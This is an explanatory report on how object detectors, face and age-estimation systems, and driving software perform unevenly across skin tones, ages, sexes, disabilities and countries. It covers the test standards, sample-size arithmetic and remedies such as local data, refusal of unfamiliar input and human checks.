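Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested whether object detectors miss pedestrians with darker skin more often. They had annotators sort the pedestrians in a large American collection of driving images into a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned group. Standard detectors were about five percentage points less accurate on the darker-skinned group. Neither the time of day nor objects that partly hid the pedestrians explained the gap.

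Lighter-skinned pedestrians were also several times as common in the images, so the makeup of the training data may have contributed. But as with faces, these proportions alone cannot establish this, because dark skin and clothing may stand out less from the background in some light.

Four years later, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. They added labels for age, sex and skin tone to 8,311 images and ran eight research detectors on them. The detection rate was about 20 percentage points higher for adults than for children, and about 7.5 points higher for lighter-skinned people than for darker-skinned people. The skin-tone gap grew in images with low brightness or contrast, which suggests the camera and the light played a part.

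*Bias Behind the Wheel*, a later version of the study, again found a gap of about 20 points between children and adults. It emphasizes age more than skin tone and also reports a difference between men and women at night. The large gap for children is therefore a more consistent finding in this group's work than the gap by skin tone.

Children may be rare in the training images, and they are also small, which generally makes them harder to detect. At the same distance, a child 1.1 m tall appears about 63% as tall in the picture as a 1.75 m adult, and covers only about 40% of the area if their proportions are similar. To separate the effect of size from that of training data, researchers could compare a child 20 m away with an adult about 32 m away, since both would be equally tall in the picture. If the detector still missed the child more often, size alone could not be the reason.

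These studies tested research detectors on single photographs. A production car's cameras record a pedestrian in many successive frames, and the car may also have radar, so it may detect a child that a detector would miss in one image. The extra frames help less if the detector keeps missing the child for the same reason, and each missed frame leaves the car less distance to brake.

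## Tests that reveal the gap before deployment

Li and colleagues could measure the gap between children and adults because they had labelled the pedestrians by age. To find such gaps before release, a developer needs separate results for each group, from tests with the cameras, lighting and users expected in service. Each group also has to be large enough to give a reliable result, and the required number is easy to underestimate.

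### How many people are enough

Suppose a gate fails a share p of some group. If n people from the group try it independently, the chance that all of them get through is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains plausible is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for larger n

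| People tested without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A test of 30 people from one group with no failures is only weak evidence that a gate works for that group. A gate that fails 5% of the group would still pass about 21% of such tests.

Testing 300 people is enough to keep the plausible failure rate below the 1% target only if nobody fails. A gate with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the target, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 300 people without a failure. With one failure, the tester needs about 475 people in total to stay below the target, and with two failures about 630.

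It takes more people still to show that two groups differ. For a test with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 1% and 2%, this gives about 2,300 people per group, more than the Department of Homeland Security's whole checkpoint trial had.

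Extra attempts by the same people don't solve the problem. If 30 volunteers each try the gate ten times, the tester has 300 attempts but still only 30 faces, and a cause of failure that persists for one person will affect all ten of that person's attempts.

Testing for false matches takes fewer people because a tester can pair everyone with everyone else. A group of 300 gives 300 · 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs of different people. If the system matches none of these pairs, the false match rate is probably below about 1 in 15,000, although the real uncertainty is larger because each person appears in 299 pairs. Both people in a pair have to come from the same group, since most false matches occur between members of the same group.

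### Combined groups

Take older women with dark skin who wear glasses. Suppose that half of the volunteers in a trial are women, 20% are over 65, 15% have dark skin and 40% wear glasses. If these traits were independent, 0.6% of volunteers would have all four. In a trial the size of the kiosk study by Cook and colleagues, with 624 people, that is about four women. If the kiosk captured all four, its failure rate for such women could still be anything up to 53%. (Older people wear glasses more often, so the real number would be somewhat higher, but not by enough to matter.)

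A tester recruiting at random would need about 50,000 volunteers to find 300 of these women, but only 300 if they were recruited deliberately. Four yes-or-no traits make 16 combinations, though, and recruiting 300 people for each would take 4,800.

Few developers will pay for that, but a much smaller trial can expose a high failure rate. The equation for the kiosk's System B gives a failure probability of about 37% for a person of average age who wears glasses and has the darkest skin in the sample. If that is right, the chance that ten such people all get through is about 1%. It therefore makes sense to test a few people from each of the combinations that seem most likely to fail, and to recruit hundreds only for the combinations that pass.

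Testers can also ask the same volunteers to try the gate with and without glasses, or under two kinds of lamp. This separates the effect of the glasses or the lamp from differences between people. It doesn't work for age or skin tone, which a volunteer cannot change between attempts.

### The international standard for measuring gaps

ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in October 2024, is the first edition of a standard for measuring how biometric performance varies between demographic groups (ISO/IEC, 2024). It covers failures to enrol a person or capture a usable sample, matching errors, processing time and shifts in similarity scores, and applies to technology, scenario and operational tests.

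Before the trial starts, testers who follow the standard must write a plan that specifies the groups, the error measures, the size of gap that matters, and how many people they will recruit and why. They must also state what risk they accept of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and of missing one that does. The plan makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison afterwards.

The standard advises against inferring a person's group from the same image that the system analyses. A distorting lens, for example, could change both the apparent shape of the face and the matcher's score, creating a false link between the two. Testers should record group membership separately, and for sex the standard accepts only self-report or DNA. Cook and colleagues did this in the kiosk study, but the annotator in the face-detector experiment by Moussi and colleagues had only the photographs to work from.

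For two groups, the standard allows the gap to be a difference or a ratio. For three or more, one option is to divide the largest error rate by the geometric mean of all the rates. With rates of 1%, 1% and 8%, the geometric mean is 2% and the result is 4. Another option is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality and which is 0 when all groups have equal rates. Neither measure changes if every group's error rate rises tenfold, so a reader also needs the rates themselves.

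The ISO/IEC standard sets no limit on how large a gap may be, leaving that to regulators and buyers, and gives no guidance on finding the cause. It allows for combined groups, such as gender with ethnicity. It mentions glasses, make-up, injuries and disabilities as relevant but does not deal with them explicitly, so a tester could follow it in full without trying the gate on anyone with a facial difference. Work on a revision began in January 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

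### Age checks by sex and region of birth

The standard excludes software that estimates age from a face, which shops and websites can use to keep out underage customers. NIST tests this software separately. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes a common policy called Challenge-25, which admits anyone the software judges to be 25 or older and requires everyone else to prove their age another way. The seven-year margin above a legal limit of 18 allows for errors in the estimate.

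A false positive occurs when the software judges an under-age person to be 25 or older. The table gives the percentage of 17-year-olds misjudged in this way, from the August 2025 update of the results. NIST used photographs from immigration offices and treated region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. The last column is the average over both sexes and six regions.

| Algorithm | Women, East Africa | Women, East Asia | Women, Eastern Europe | Men, East Africa | Men, East Asia | Men, Eastern Europe | Average of 12 groups |
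|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, second version | 3 | 1.3 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Innovatrics, second version | 17 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Dermalog, first version | 13 | 14 | 31 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 13.4 |
| Neurotechnology, first version | 39 | 24 | 12 | 76 | 36 | 6 | 35.3 |
| Neurotechnology, second version | 8 | 26 | 14 | 12 | 37 | 6 | 16.9 |

Innovatrics let through about one in six of the East African girls, which a buyer who saw only its average would not suspect. Neurotechnology's average halved between versions, but while the rate for East African men fell from 76% to 12%, the rate for East Asian men didn't fall at all. Most algorithms have higher rates for women than for men, but the region with the highest rates varies. Dermalog's rate was highest for Eastern European women, so a buyer cannot test only the groups for which another product did badly.

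The table also shows why a summary of inequality is not enough. Among men in the six regions, the worst rate for Idemia's algorithm is 3%, while the best rate for one from the Chinese developer Hangzhuo AIlu is 34%. Yet Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm looks much fairer by Gini coefficient, with 0.15 compared with 0.75 for Idemia's.

The zero error rates for Eastern European men are also uncertain, although NIST prints them with a margin of error of zero. The smallest rate above zero for this group is 0.3%. If that represents one man, the group contains roughly 300 to 400 men, and a result of no errors is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

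The mix of ages in a test matters as much as the mix of regions. An algorithm from the American company ROC let through 2.0% of 14-year-olds and 10.3% of 17-year-olds. If 70% of the test group were 14 and the rest 17, it would let through 4.5% of the group. With the shares reversed, the same software would let through 7.8%. Hanaoka and colleagues recommend testing a live system on a group that matches the ages and sexes of the people who will use it.

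Better photographs make most of these algorithms more accurate. According to NIST's *bynn_000* (2026), a results page for one of the newer entries, the immigration-office photographs have a plain background and show people without glasses. The border photographs come from a webcam, often with poor light and a turned head. For people aged 18 to 24, the first Dermalog algorithm's age estimates were off by an average of 3.3 years with the office photographs and 5.1 years with the border ones. An algorithm from Jumio could not process 0.2% of the office photographs and 4.3% of the border ones. If a shop chooses software by its results on office portraits, its accuracy with a camera above the till may be closer to the border results.

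The software is still improving. In the update of 15 May 2026, a new Dermalog algorithm had the lowest Challenge-25 false positive rate, 1.7% with a margin of 1.0 point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Innovatrics reduced its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years. In February, an algorithm from ROC had an error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest for that group at the time, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, finds that the rankings change with the demographic group, the image resolution and the age threshold, so no algorithm is best for every purpose.

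NIST runs the algorithms on stored photographs, so a scenario test is needed to measure what happens when a teenager can move, try again or put on make-up.

### The EU test for speed-limit displays

For cars, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out what an intelligent speed assistance system must do before a new type of vehicle can go on sale. It requires tests of individual signs and a long drive on public roads.

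For the sign tests, an independent laboratory chooses at least three different signs that show a number, including electronic ones, and makes sure the car's map doesn't contain them. The display must show the right limit no later than two seconds after the car passes each sign. The laboratory also tests at least three signs that imply a limit without stating it, such as the end of a numbered limit. The manufacturer can use documents to show that the car handles all other signs.

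The road test covers 400 km, though it may stop after 300 km if the results have settled. Urban roads, rural roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be driven in darkness. The car passes if it determines the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road.

The manufacturer, the laboratory and the approval authority agree on the test route in advance. They are supposed to avoid a route so extreme that it alone would decide the result, but the route need not cross a border. For other EU countries, the manufacturer has to identify difficult situations, check the map data and explain in writing how the system handles them. The laboratory assesses these documents.

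An annex lists the speed-limit signs of each EU member state, and its draft, the European Commission's *Catalogue of road signs* (2021), gives the reading the system should produce for each category of vehicle. Developers therefore have an official list of the national variants their training images need to cover. Many countries outside the EU do not offer such a list.

The requirements do not cover damaged or partly hidden signs, fog, heavy rain, snow or blinding sun, which are some of the conditions in which recognisers are most likely to fail. Where a limit depends on something like the time of day, the system may assume the most common case.

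### What a pass mark for distance hides

A test route might include 100 km of urban roads, 100 km of rural roads and 200 km of motorway, with 10 km of the urban roads in 30 km/h zones. A car that shows 50 km/h in all of those zones but the correct limit everywhere else would score 97.5% overall and 90% on urban roads, and would pass comfortably. The car in the Belgian test had this kind of fault, displaying the wrong limit in most 30 km/h zones.

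The score is an average weighted by distance:

share correct = Σ (share of distance under sign type g) · (share correct for g)

This is the same kind of sum that plain training minimises, and it gives rare cases little weight for the same reason. A sign that applies for 300 metres covers less than 0.1% of a 400 km route, so the car could misread 30 such signs and lose only 2.25 percentage points.

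Scoring by distance also gives slow roads little weight, even though pedestrians are far more common there. Driving 10 km at 30 km/h takes 20 minutes, as long as driving 40 km of motorway at 120 km/h. Scoring by time would therefore give each kilometre on the slower road four times as much weight as a kilometre of motorway.

The separate sign tests only partly make up for this. If a recogniser fails on 30% of sign types and the laboratory picks three types at random, the car has a 34% chance of reading all three correctly. A laboratory that deliberately picks unusual signs is more likely to find the failures.

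Driving past every national variant of a sign often enough to test it is not practical, because limiting the plausible error rate to 1% for each of 200 variants would take about 60,000 error-free passes. A test on photographs could reach such numbers, since the TS-1M collection alone has more than a million images. Regulators could ask manufacturers to document their accuracy for each sign and country, and then have the laboratory check the worst results on the road. The road test would still be necessary because a photograph test would not catch a fault in the map or in the rule for where a zone ends.

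Car buyers can also look at safety ratings. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars up to five stars, awards points for speed-limit information. It also gives credit for handling conditional limits, such as those that depend on the time or weather, which the EU approval test largely leaves out. ANCAP, Euro NCAP's counterpart for Australia and New Zealand, uses closely related protocols. Both schemes combine the points for speed assistance with those for many other features, so a buyer cannot tell from the stars whether a car can read a particular country's signs.

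### The AI Act's rule on representative data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The data must also suit the people and place the provider intends the system for, and the provider must check it for gaps and possible biases. The Act doesn't set a minimum share or number for any group, so the provider has to work out the sample sizes.

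The rule covers fewer access systems than it appears to. The Act's high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, such as a camera that compares passers-by with a watch list. It excludes systems whose only purpose is to verify that a person is who they claim to be, such as most phone locks and passport gates. A door system that checks a face against those of all enrolled staff is a borderline case, because the Act defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, and employees may deliberately present their faces. Software that monitors students for cheating in exams is listed under education, so a product like the one Robin Pocornie used could be covered even though it doesn't identify anyone.

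Cars fall largely outside Article 10, because the Act leaves their requirements to vehicle-approval law.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies the rule to listed systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

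## Repairs: local data, refusing unfamiliar input, and human checks

When a test exposes a gap, the most direct repair is to collect the missing data and retrain. The London company Wayve has done this in several countries, and its results give a rough idea of how much local driving data a new country requires.

### Wayve's move to the United States

Wayve builds its driving software around one large neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, an approach called end-to-end learning. It expanded to the United States in late October 2024 with a network that had never trained on right-hand traffic. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of US data and fortyfold after 500. The company collected those hours in eight weeks (James, 2025, *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*).

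These are Wayve's own ratios, and neither article gives the absolute rates behind them. A fortyfold improvement could mean that the driver has to step in every 40 km instead of every kilometre, or every 4,000 km instead of every 100.

EV Magazine describes the network's final US performance as comparable to the British level, and James says it approached that level. If so, the ratios imply that the network started in the US at roughly one-fortieth of its British level. Early results in Germany, before any fine-tuning on German data, were three times better than the first US tests, but by the same reckoning still only about a thirteenth of the British level. Germany was easier in one respect, because the network had already trained on American roads, where traffic also keeps to the right.

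Some of the gain from local data can come from remembering particular streets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) examines a wide junction in Boston that has no lane markings. Two networks trained on drives through it followed the usual path and scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then retrained the same two designs on data split by location. One turned right, out of the drivable area, and scored 0, while the other drifted left but still scored 0.84. Remembering routes helps a taxi that drives the same streets every day, but a test on those streets overstates how well the car would do elsewhere. Neither EV Magazine nor James reports whether Wayve tested on streets not covered in the 500 hours.

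In 2025 Wayve drove one network through 90 cities in 90 days without retraining it. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (Wayve, 2025) reports that 14% of the cities, or about 13, had no prior data, and another 47% had only sparse data from carmakers or other companies. All the drives were supervised, but the announcement doesn't give the number of interventions. The drives totaled over 10,000 hours, or about 111 per city, so a fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours would not appear in about nine cities out of ten.

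The company next expanded to Japan, where traffic drives on the left as in Britain. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reports that the car completed its first drives on the first day and doubled its score on an internal measure within a month. EVMagz reports that a later version, with 2% Japanese data, improved performance by up to 275% in Japan and 150% in Britain. Such a small share of Japanese data can hardly explain the whole British gain, so other changes to the network probably contributed.

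By early 2026 Wayve had driven in more than 500 cities without fine-tuning for any of them, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. But the network's training data came from over 70 countries, so many of those cities may not have been entirely new to it. In September, Wayve (2026) announced supervised rides in London through Uber. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the law requires a human in these cars because they hold private hire licences, and that the service did not use Britain's new permit route for driverless taxis. The rides therefore cannot yet show how the car would drive without a human in it to supervise.

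### Why data from several countries can help in each

James reports that training on British, American and German data together improved Wayve's performance in every region more than training on local data alone. One likely reason is that the most dangerous situations are rare everywhere and look similar from country to country. If a child runs out from behind a bus once per 1,000 hours of driving on average, 500 hours of local data have a 61% chance of containing no example. Adding 5,000 hours from other countries would raise the expected number of examples from 0.5 to 5.5.

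Training on foreign signs can also make a network less reliant on shortcuts. Polish warning signs, for instance, have a yellow background, so including them discourages the network from relying on the white background of German ones. This may help it recognize faded or dirty signs in Germany.

A pooled data set is usually larger, however, so volume alone might explain its advantage. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, compared training sets of equal size. The networks gave each traffic scene a "surprise" score, where lower is better, and were tested on scenes from Miami and Austin. Networks trained on 63,000 scenarios from a mix of two collections averaged 0.228, compared with 0.273 for networks trained on the same number from just one of them, recorded in Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore. Training on 200,000 scenarios from only the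 other collection, which also supplied the test scenes, gave 0.264, so the mix did better with about a third of the data. Less surprise does not necessarily mean better driving, though, and the equal-sized comparison rests on three training runs for each mix.

Pooling data across countries helps less where the rules differ. Most American states let a driver turn right at a red light after stopping, while Germany forbids it unless a sign allows it. Because the same scene can require different outputs (concept shift), the network also needs some indication of which country it is in.

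Researchers are also trying to adapt driving software with less local data. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses a reward for good driving instead of recordings of local drivers. Software from Singapore adapted this way did substantially better in Boston and Pittsburgh than the unadapted version.

Another method adjusts the network while the car is in use. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested it on a network trained only in Boston, where 0.01% of its planned paths led to a collision. In three districts of Singapore the results were:

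| District | Collisions before adjustment | Collisions after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The adjustment helped everywhere, but in Holland Village the rate remained almost 50 times as high as in Boston.

### The wheelchair that moves backwards

More data can make an error worse if the new examples all show the same pattern. Jutta Treviranus directs a research centre for inclusive design at OCAD University in Canada. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) describes a friend with cerebral palsy who uses his feet to push his wheelchair backwards, faster than most pedestrians walk, while craning his neck to look behind him. Treviranus predicts that automated vehicles will misinterpret people like him but does not report a test.

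The American Foundation for the Blind cites a 2018 piece by Treviranus for an experiment in which a simulated vehicle "consistently collided" with a woman in a wheelchair. According to *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), the system failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should proceed through the intersection.

1Cademy's *Disability as an AI Outlier*, a brief retelling on a learning website, reports that later models, trained to recognise people in wheelchairs, ran her over with "greater confidence". It attributes this to an assumption that wheelchairs always move forwards. Moura's and AFB's descriptions of the test do not mention the rise in confidence. None of the three gives the number of trials or any confidence scores, and Moura calls the evidence anecdotal. The story is a useful warning but weak evidence of how any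 particular car would behave.

The effect is at least plausible. Imagine software that estimates the chance that a wheelchair will move in the direction it faces, and that starts with no preference. After n wheelchairs that all moved forwards, a standard estimate is

chance that the next one moves forwards = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula gives 92% after ten wheelchairs and 99.9% after a thousand. A neural network does not use this formula, but training on many similar examples can raise its confidence in the same way. A wheelchair user about to cross the road backwards faces away from it, so the software would predict, with growing confidence, that the wheelchair will move out of the car's path.

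The obvious remedy is to include people who move backwards in the training data, but a target for the number of wheelchair users would not ensure this. Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019), in *Disability, Bias, and AI*, stress how much people differ even when they identify as having the same disability. Treviranus adds that developers often remove unusual records as noise when they clean data, so the few relevant examples may disappear before training starts.

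Opinions also differ on synthetic data. *WheelPose* (2024) says disabled people are scarce in training data because the collection methods are hard for them to take part in. It proposes generating images of wheelchair users and having people review the postures. Moura does not want synthetic data to replace better real data, but also warns that collecting more information about disabled people can expose them to surveillance and discrimination. Generated images could fill a known gap without recording anyone on the street, but they would still leave out backwards movement unless a designer had thought of it.

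### Refusing unfamiliar input

A system can also decline to answer when an image is unlike anything in its training set. Nearest-neighbour detection does this with feature vectors. Engineers store the vectors of the training images. For a new image x, the software measures the distance from its vector to each stored one and takes the k-th smallest:

s(x) = distance from x to its k-th closest training image

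If s(x) is above a chosen cut-off, the software refuses to classify the image.

In an invented example, each vector has only two numbers, and the four training images lie at (3, 0), (0, 4), (3, 4) and (12, 5). The engineer sets k to 3 and the cut-off to 6.

| New image | Distances to the training images, in order | Third smallest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At (0, 0) | 3, 4, 5, 13 | 5 | Accept |
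| At (12, 9) | 4, 10.3, 12.7, 13 | 12.7 | Refuse |

With k = 1, the distances would be 3 and 4, and the software would accept both images. The image at (12, 9) has only one close neighbour, which may be an unusual or mislabelled photograph. Measuring the distance to the third-closest image reduces the influence of one such photograph.

Engineers can choose the cut-off without any unfamiliar images, for instance by picking the value that accepts 95% of familiar test images. The system would then refuse one familiar image in 20. But they can learn how many unfamiliar images it will catch only by testing it on some.

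The system may also refuse members of rare groups more often, because they have fewer close neighbours in the training set. If a group makes up 5% of users, an overall refusal rate of 5% could mean refusing 43% of that group and 3% of everyone else. The system would make fewer wrong decisions about the group, but it would turn many of its members away.

The distance can also miss small differences. Wu and colleagues used it to choose street locations rather than to refuse images. Choosing a quarter of the Polish images this way helped hardly more than choosing a quarter at random, though the method did better in Sweden and France. A yellow triangle may barely change a vector that describes a whole street photograph, so measuring the distance for the cropped sign might work better.

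Jaiswal's surprise score could also flag unfamiliar scenes. The published averages differ between training sets, but they are not enough to tell whether any cut-off would separate familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones.

Even with a perfect measure of unfamiliarity, a system would accept a sign that looks familiar but has a new meaning. A British "50" is in miles per hour rather than kilometres per hour, but it has practically the same feature vector as a French one. A recogniser trained in France would find many close neighbours and accept it, because the distance depends only on the image.

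A system that refuses unfamiliar input also needs a safe fallback. A gate can stay shut until somebody comes, but a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second. If the car cannot read a speed limit sign, it can leave the limit display blank, use the limit stored in its map, or alert the driver.

### Who waits for the clerk

At an access point, the alternative is usually a person. When Cook and colleagues reran the old face detector on the kiosk photographs, its estimated failure rate was 0.28% for the lightest skin in the sample and 24.34% for the darkest. With 1,000 people in each group, the number sent to a clerk would be

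lightest skin: 1,000 · 0.0028 ≈ 3

darkest skin: 1,000 · 0.2434 ≈ 243

Almost 99% of the people at the desk would then have the darkest skin. If each check took two minutes, the clerk would spend six minutes on the lighter-skinned group and just over eight hours on the darker-skinned group, which is more than one clerk could finish in an eight-hour shift.

The operator might still consider the system a success, because it spares the staff about seven checks out of eight. Most of the remaining burden falls on darker-skinned travellers, who wait longer, may miss a flight, and have to prove their identity while others walk through.

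The margin of error is wide, and the estimates for the live kiosk were lower, at about 5 and 80 per 1,000.

The delay also depends on what the person at the desk has to do. The Transportation Security Administration's manual photo step takes two or three seconds, because an officer only has to help the camera take a picture. At three seconds each, 243 people would need about 12 minutes. An operator can therefore remove much of the unfairness without fixing the detector by making the manual route nearly as quick as the automatic one and staffing it for the group that needs it most.

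For other uses, the remedy may be extra time. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) suggests that extra time can be a reasonable accommodation in some cases where AI systems evaluate disabled people. It might help a student whose exam software repeatedly fails to detect them, but not a traveller with a connection to catch.

Human checks do little about false matches, because a system that accepts an impostor does not call the clerk. The clerk can also be wrong, especially about faces of another race. The human review that Uber described did not prevent Manjang from losing his work.

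### Country rules, maps and operating limits

Some gaps are better fixed with a rule than with more examples. Software that knows which country the car is in can convert British speed limits from miles per hour, forbid right turns at red lights in Germany, and apply Belgium's ban on overtaking in cycle streets. Somebody has to write and update these rules for every country.

Companies disagree about how much of this work is necessary. In Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues that the company can enter new markets quickly because it does not need to map roads or write code for local quirks. His colleague Vijay Badrinarayanan says that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody predicted. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, also uses end-to-end networks but keeps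 rules and maps alongside them, because it considers the networks insufficient "to guarantee safety at scale". Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick expects end-to-end systems to reach the market faster, but would not call either approach safer.

Written rules are easier to repair than a learned model. If a car governed by written rules stops applying a 30 km/h zone's limit at the next junction, engineers can look for the faulty line and correct it. Nissan plans to use Wayve's software, but Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

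For speed limits, a map can make up for signs that the camera misses or cannot interpret. Suppose the camera is wrong about 5% of limits and the map about 2%, and that their errors are independent. Both would be wrong about 0.1% of limits, and exactly one would be wrong about 6.8%. When they disagree, there is an error, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which source is wrong. Showing the lower limit would protect pedestrians, but it could also make a car slow down sharply on a motorway. The errors are also not always independent. At roadworks, for example, the map may lack a temporary limit, and the camera may misread the sign that shows it.

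A company can also restrict a system to the places where it was tested. Waymo offers paid rides in about a dozen cities after more than a decade of development. A carmaker could switch off a driver-assistance function at the border of a country where it has not tested the function enough.

Access systems can restrict their conditions in a similar way. A booth with even lighting and a plain background would produce images closer to the kiosk study's enrolment photographs, which even the old detector handled with little trouble. But a gate that everyone must use cannot be limited to the kinds of people in its training set, because that would exclude everyone else.

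### Separate thresholds for different groups

An operator could reduce the gap in false matches by using a stricter threshold for groups with higher false match rates. This requires knowing each person's group. If visitors state their own group, an impostor can name the one with the loosest threshold, and estimating the group from the face adds another source of error. It is safer to attach the threshold to the enrolled person's record, which an impostor cannot change at the gate.

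Setting a stricter threshold for one racial group could also be unlawful, since the system would reject more of that group's genuine users because of their race. Under Britain's Equality Act, treating people less favourably because of race is direct discrimination, which an operator generally cannot justify by pointing to a good purpose. Data protection law in Britain and the EU also puts special restrictions on the use of data about racial origin.

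A developer could instead set a threshold for each enrolled person without recording anyone's group. The software would compare that person's photograph with those of many strangers and set the threshold so that only, say, one in 10,000 strangers reaches it. People in a crowded region of the feature space would automatically get stricter thresholds. They might still be falsely rejected more often, which could amount to indirect discrimination, but the law allows an operator to defend that as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

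### Signs that are easier for machines to read

Road agencies can also change the signs. The 2023 edition of the US Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the national standard for signs and road markings, has a new part on automated vehicles. It advises agencies to make clear which lane or road a sign applies to. This would help where a lower speed limit applies only to an exit lane.

A clearer sign helps every make of car, including old cars that no longer receive software updates. But a new design is unfamiliar at first. In the experiment by Maletzky and colleagues, networks trained on the current Austrian signs failed on about a fifth of the proposed replacements. Agencies that redesign a sign would therefore need to publish the new version well before they put it up, so manufacturers can add it to their training data. Changes to a sign's position, lighting or flicker rate do not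 create this problem because the design stays the same.
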